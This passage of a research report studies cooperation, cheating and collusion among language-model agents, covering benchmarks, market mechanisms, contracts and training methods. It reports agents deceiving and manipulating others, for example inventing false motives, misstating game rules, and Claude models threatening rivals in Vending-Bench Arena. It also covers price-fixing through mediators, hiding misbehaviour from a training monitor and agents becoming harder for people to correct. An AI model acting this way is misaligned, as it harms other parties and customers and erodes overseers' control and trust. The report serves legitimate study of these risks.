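| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the gains grew under copying, partly because copying removed models that used the mechanisms badly. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, for example, often failed to delegate to a mediator that would have earned them more.

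Copying had the opposite effect in Willis and colleagues' large groups, where it spread selfish instructions and ruined cooperation. The results are compatible, because copying spreads whatever behaviour scores well, and a good mechanism makes cooperation score well. However, the games in CoopEval had only two or three players, and small groups also did better in Willis and colleagues' simulation. It is unclear whether 64 agents would agree on a mediator, or whether repetition alone would be enough to make them cooperate.

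Contracts raised the agents' total score but divided the points unevenly, so the higher total may not satisfy an owner whose agent signed a bad contract. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14 on average, more than it would have scored if everyone had cooperated, because contracts can move points from one player to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes too nice.

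Reputation probably did poorly because a record of past moves is hard to interpret. An agent that defects against a known cheat may be punishing it fairly, but a stranger who sees only the defection can't tell. The version that also showed the records of a partner's past partners supplied the missing information, yet it did worse, perhaps because the models handled long histories badly. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (Tewolde) suggests another cause, that the agents had no way to agree on a shared standard for judging records.

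Tewolde also describes a follow-up experiment on cooperation between agents that tend to make similar decisions. Models cooperated more when told that their partner was similar to them, but an arbitrary similarity score increased cooperation about as much as one from a meaningful test. A dishonest agent could exploit this by claiming to be similar to its victim.

### When some traders cheat

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tried a wider range of mechanisms in a more complicated setting. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent could accept a trade, take the goods and deliver nothing. Over 200 rounds, the researchers gradually added 16 simple programs that always cheated.

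| Mechanism | Average earnings of an honest agent |
|---|---|
| A mediator carries out the trade for both sides | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop partners and choose new ones | 1,352 |
| A regulator fines and suspends cheats | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for not delivering | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| A court that charges a fee for complaints | 852 |
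| Agents pay to punish one another | 685 |

Mediation did well again, but contracts did worse than no mechanism. Agents had to negotiate a separate contract for each trade, and they rejected many proposals or let them lapse. They completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could just send messages. They also broke 21% of the contracts that came due. In CoopEval, by contrast, the players needed only one contract for a whole game. The agents in the market could also recognise the neighbours they traded with, so they already had some protection against cheats.

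Letting agents choose their partners seems to help cooperation more than showing them a score. Ng and Shen cite a 2025 experiment by Fu and colleagues in which cooperation rose from 19% to 85% once agents could cut ties with defectors.

The researchers then used language models as attackers and rewrote their instructions five times to make the attacks more harmful. The best attack reduced honest agents' earnings under mediation by 13%. The attackers mentioned real trades that were on record, but made up motives that nobody could check. For example, they told an agent that its partner was saving the best offers for someone else.

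Ng and Shen ran each condition only once. Honest agents earned 14% more under one early attack, so differences of about that size may be partly luck. Mediation's 29% lead over messages alone is more convincing than the small gaps between messages, contracts and reputation scores.

The mediator in this market was also free, honest and unable to make mistakes. A real mediator would probably charge a fee and might favour its biggest customers.

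Mediators and contracts can also help agents collude. In the earlier example of three shops, each earns 200 a day at the cartel price and about 600 on the day it undercuts the others. A contract that charged an undercutter more than 400 would keep the price high even if the shops never met again. Competition law bans such contracts, but a platform that automatically enforced every agreement between agents would enforce them too.

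### What contracts leave out

A contract can only depend on things that someone can observe and verify. Suppose two agents agree to send a shared service at most ten requests a minute. That limit wastes capacity on a quiet night and may be too high on a busy day. If the contract can't take account of how busy the service is, no single limit suits both times.

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) proves that selfish agents will fall short of the best outcome under any contract that can't distinguish such situations. The proof assumes that every contract leaves some situations in which the best outcome is not an equilibrium for selfish agents. This assumption contains most of the conclusion, so the result's practical value depends on how often the assumption holds.

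Researchers tested five models in a prisoner's dilemma where each player also chose how much effort to put in. A program enforced contracts between the players, but these could depend only on whether a player cooperated, not on its effort. Selfish agents cooperated 82% of the time under these contracts but often put in little effort. They earned 63% as much as agents told to maximise the group's total, even though those agents had no contract. When there was no hidden effort, the gap between selfish and group-minded agents under enforced contracts was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

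In a version of the fishing game, agents also wrote poor contracts when a good one was possible. They set catch limits far too low and renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which the contract was clearly wasteful. Written agreements that nobody enforced raised total catches above what agents managed with discussion alone, but enforced contracts did not, perhaps because agents could ignore a bad limit only when it wasn't enforced.

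Huang and colleagues conclude that agents should care about others' welfare as well as their owner's. But they created such agents with an instruction in the prompt, which an owner could delete. Without the instruction, four of the five models showed little or no concern for the other player's points, so developers who want considerate agents would probably have to train models to be considerate. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that a single selfish agent can make a group of considerate agents collapse.

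### Training agents to cooperate without being exploited

Long before language models, researchers tried to teach small programs to cooperate. They used multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by playing with one another. They let the programs reward one another, penalised them for unequal outcomes, or trained them to account for how their moves would affect what the others learned.

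Anwar and colleagues doubted in 2024 that these results would carry over to language models. A language model starts with biases from human text and no explicit objective, so the same training might lead it to a different equilibrium. The older methods also need a lot of practice, which takes a lot of compute with a model thousands of times larger.

Ordinary training may make cooperation harder to sustain. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) followed seven families of small open models through three stages: learning to predict text, fine-tuning on example answers, and further training on preferences or scores. At each stage, copies of the model played 200 rounds of several social dilemmas. When the players could see forty past rounds instead of two, average cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point at the first stage, 8 at the second and 11 at the third.

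With forty rounds visible, first-stage models contributed 57% of the time in the public goods game with the lowest return, compared with 34% and 31% at the later stages. But doubling the return raised the first-stage models' rate only slightly, to 60%. Some of their apparent cooperation may therefore have been close to random, and the later training may have taught the models to respond to the payoffs.

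Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models directly on social dilemmas. In one game, two players divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other, and which player values them more changes from round to round. Each player has only its own half of the information needed to work out who that is, so they exchange messages before proposing a split. If they tell the truth and always give the coins to whoever values them more, each averages 50 points a round. If both always demand everything, each gets half the coins and averages 27.5.

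When each player learned from its own points alone, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up greedy. Training both players on their combined points produced excellent partners that were easy to exploit. The researchers therefore adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. In simplified form, the method reinforces a move according to

own advantage + β × own recent advantages × other player's advantage.

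A player's advantage is how much better than usual things turned out for it, and β sets the weight of the second part. Suppose a generous move has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner, and β is 0.5. If the agent's recent advantages add up to 2, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, so training makes the generous move more likely. If they add up to −2, the total is −4, and training makes the move less likely. The agent therefore learns to be generous only while the relationship is going well.

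| What the agent learned from | Points with a similar agent | Points against a greedy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Its own points | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' points | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gave up some of the gains from full cooperation in return for much better protection. Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to earn as much as possible from a partner that could no longer learn. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, the new agent learned to cheat. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock in the rock-paper-scissors rules that determined the roles, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Against an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the new agent learned to cooperate.

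The method isn't reliable yet. Two of the eight training runs with Qwen produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, broke down. The trained agents also partly exploited partners that always cooperated. All the games had two players, so an agent always knew whom to reward or punish, which it wouldn't in an anonymous group of 64.

Agents that are good at influencing others can also use that skill selfishly. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes agents that steered what their partners learned. In some games this led both players to cooperate, but in others it led the partner to make whichever choices earned the steering agent the most.

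### Why training against one failure can cause another

Anderson argues that training agents against one of conflict, collusion or exploitation can make another worse. Developers already train agents to work as helpers under a lead agent, which should make them better teammates, but an agent that easily drops its own task for the group's is also easier to recruit into a cartel. OpenAI believes that training its agents as helpers was an important reason they were ready to defer to one another in the Hugging Face incident.

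An agent trained to make money against rivals may learn to threaten and deceive them, as happened with Claude models in Vending-Bench Arena. Anderson adds that an agent trained to resist pressure from other agents may become harder for people to correct. Rewarding each agent for its share of a team's success is a possible compromise, but it gives agents a reason to exaggerate their contributions and hide useful work from one another.

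A second model could penalise bad behaviour during training, but agents may learn to hide it if undetected cheating still earns a high reward.

In Piche and colleagues' results, the most cooperative agents were also the easiest to exploit, which is part of this tension. Advantage Alignment reduces the tension between two players but does not prevent collusion. The method teaches agents to reward cooperation and punish defection, which is also what a seller's agent does when it keeps its price high while its rival does and cuts it when the rival cuts.

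An agent would have to consider how cooperation affects those outside the group to tell good cooperation from bad. In the three-shop example, the cartel gains 600 a day while customers lose 760, so an agent that weighed customers' losses equally with the shops' gains would refuse to join. A developer could include customers' losses in the training score, but the shops' owners would probably prefer an agent trained without them.

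### Identity and records

Fines, contracts and reputations all depend on knowing who did what. If agents can easily open new accounts, they can cheat, abandon their old names and start again. CoopEval suggests that current models would make this problem worse. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so an agent could have done better by repeatedly posing as a newcomer.

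An agent's identity also has to be traceable to its owner. Otherwise, one person can run five agents that vouch for one another, or keep using an agent under a new name after a platform bans it. But a platform could verify owners privately and reveal their names only to a court, which would protect honest users who don't want strangers to know what they buy.

In the United States, this work was at an early stage in 2026. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had started a programme on agents' identity, security and ability to work together. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards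 could apply to agents. Their paper was a draft for public comment and did not require any agent to identify itself.

Sellers' agents could also use detailed records to detect a rival's secret discounts and hold a cartel together. Records of who caused harm are therefore safer with a regulator or platform than with competitors.

### Liability when no single agent is at fault

Liability could work like the penalty in the public goods game. A free-rider gains 1 − k/n but deprives each of the other n − 1 players of k/n. With k = 2, the total harm is 1.5 in a group of four and about 1.97 in a group of 64. The harm exceeds the gain whenever k is above 1, so making each owner pay for the harm its agent did to the others would be enough to make every selfish agent contribute.

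But this works only if someone can trace the harm to the free-riders. If a court could not identify them and instead divided the cost equally among all the players, each free-rider would pay only 1/n of the harm it caused. That payment would be about 0.38 in the group of four and 0.03 in the group of 64, so free-riding would still be profitable in both.

A court could instead fine every player whenever the total fell short, which requires no individual records. A large enough fine gives each player a reason to contribute if everyone else does. But if each agent accidentally fails to contribute in 1% of rounds, all the owners in a group of 64 would have to pay the fine in 47% of rounds.

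A simpler answer for a crowded online service is to charge for each request, and to charge more at busy times, because nobody then has to prove that an agent did anything wrong. This would have been difficult for SourceHut because the crawlers visiting it came from tens of thousands of addresses and had no accounts to charge.

Competition law already covers some cases, but it applies to companies that coordinate, so it would be little help against a thousand owners whose agents each sent an ordinary number of requests. Future rules could split the cost among such owners, but this would require better records than most websites keep.

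### Testing agents together before release

Developers publish safety test results in system cards, but few of those tests involve several agents. Anderson found in August 2026 that, apart from some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5, the only multi-agent test in system cards was Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business. A developer can therefore release a model without reporting how it treats other agents outside that simulation.

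Testing every combination of agents would be impractical. Ten models can form 715 different groups of four, counting groups with several copies of the same model. If each agent can also have either a selfish or a cooperative instruction, there are 8,855 possible groups. These counts leave out different tasks, longer histories and new models that other developers will release.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes finding properties of individual agents that predict how their interactions will turn out, then testing for those properties. Measuring whether an agent responds to a defection without escalating, for example, would take much less work than measuring the behaviour of thousands of groups. But researchers would first have to show that such a property causes better outcomes, and a model that passes when tested alone may still behave differently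 among copies of itself.

Tewolde proposes "mechanism cards" for the platforms where agents meet. A card would describe what a mechanism needs to work, what its designers can prove about it, how it performed with real models and what went wrong. A card for a mediator, for example, could report whether sellers' agents had used the mediator to fix prices.
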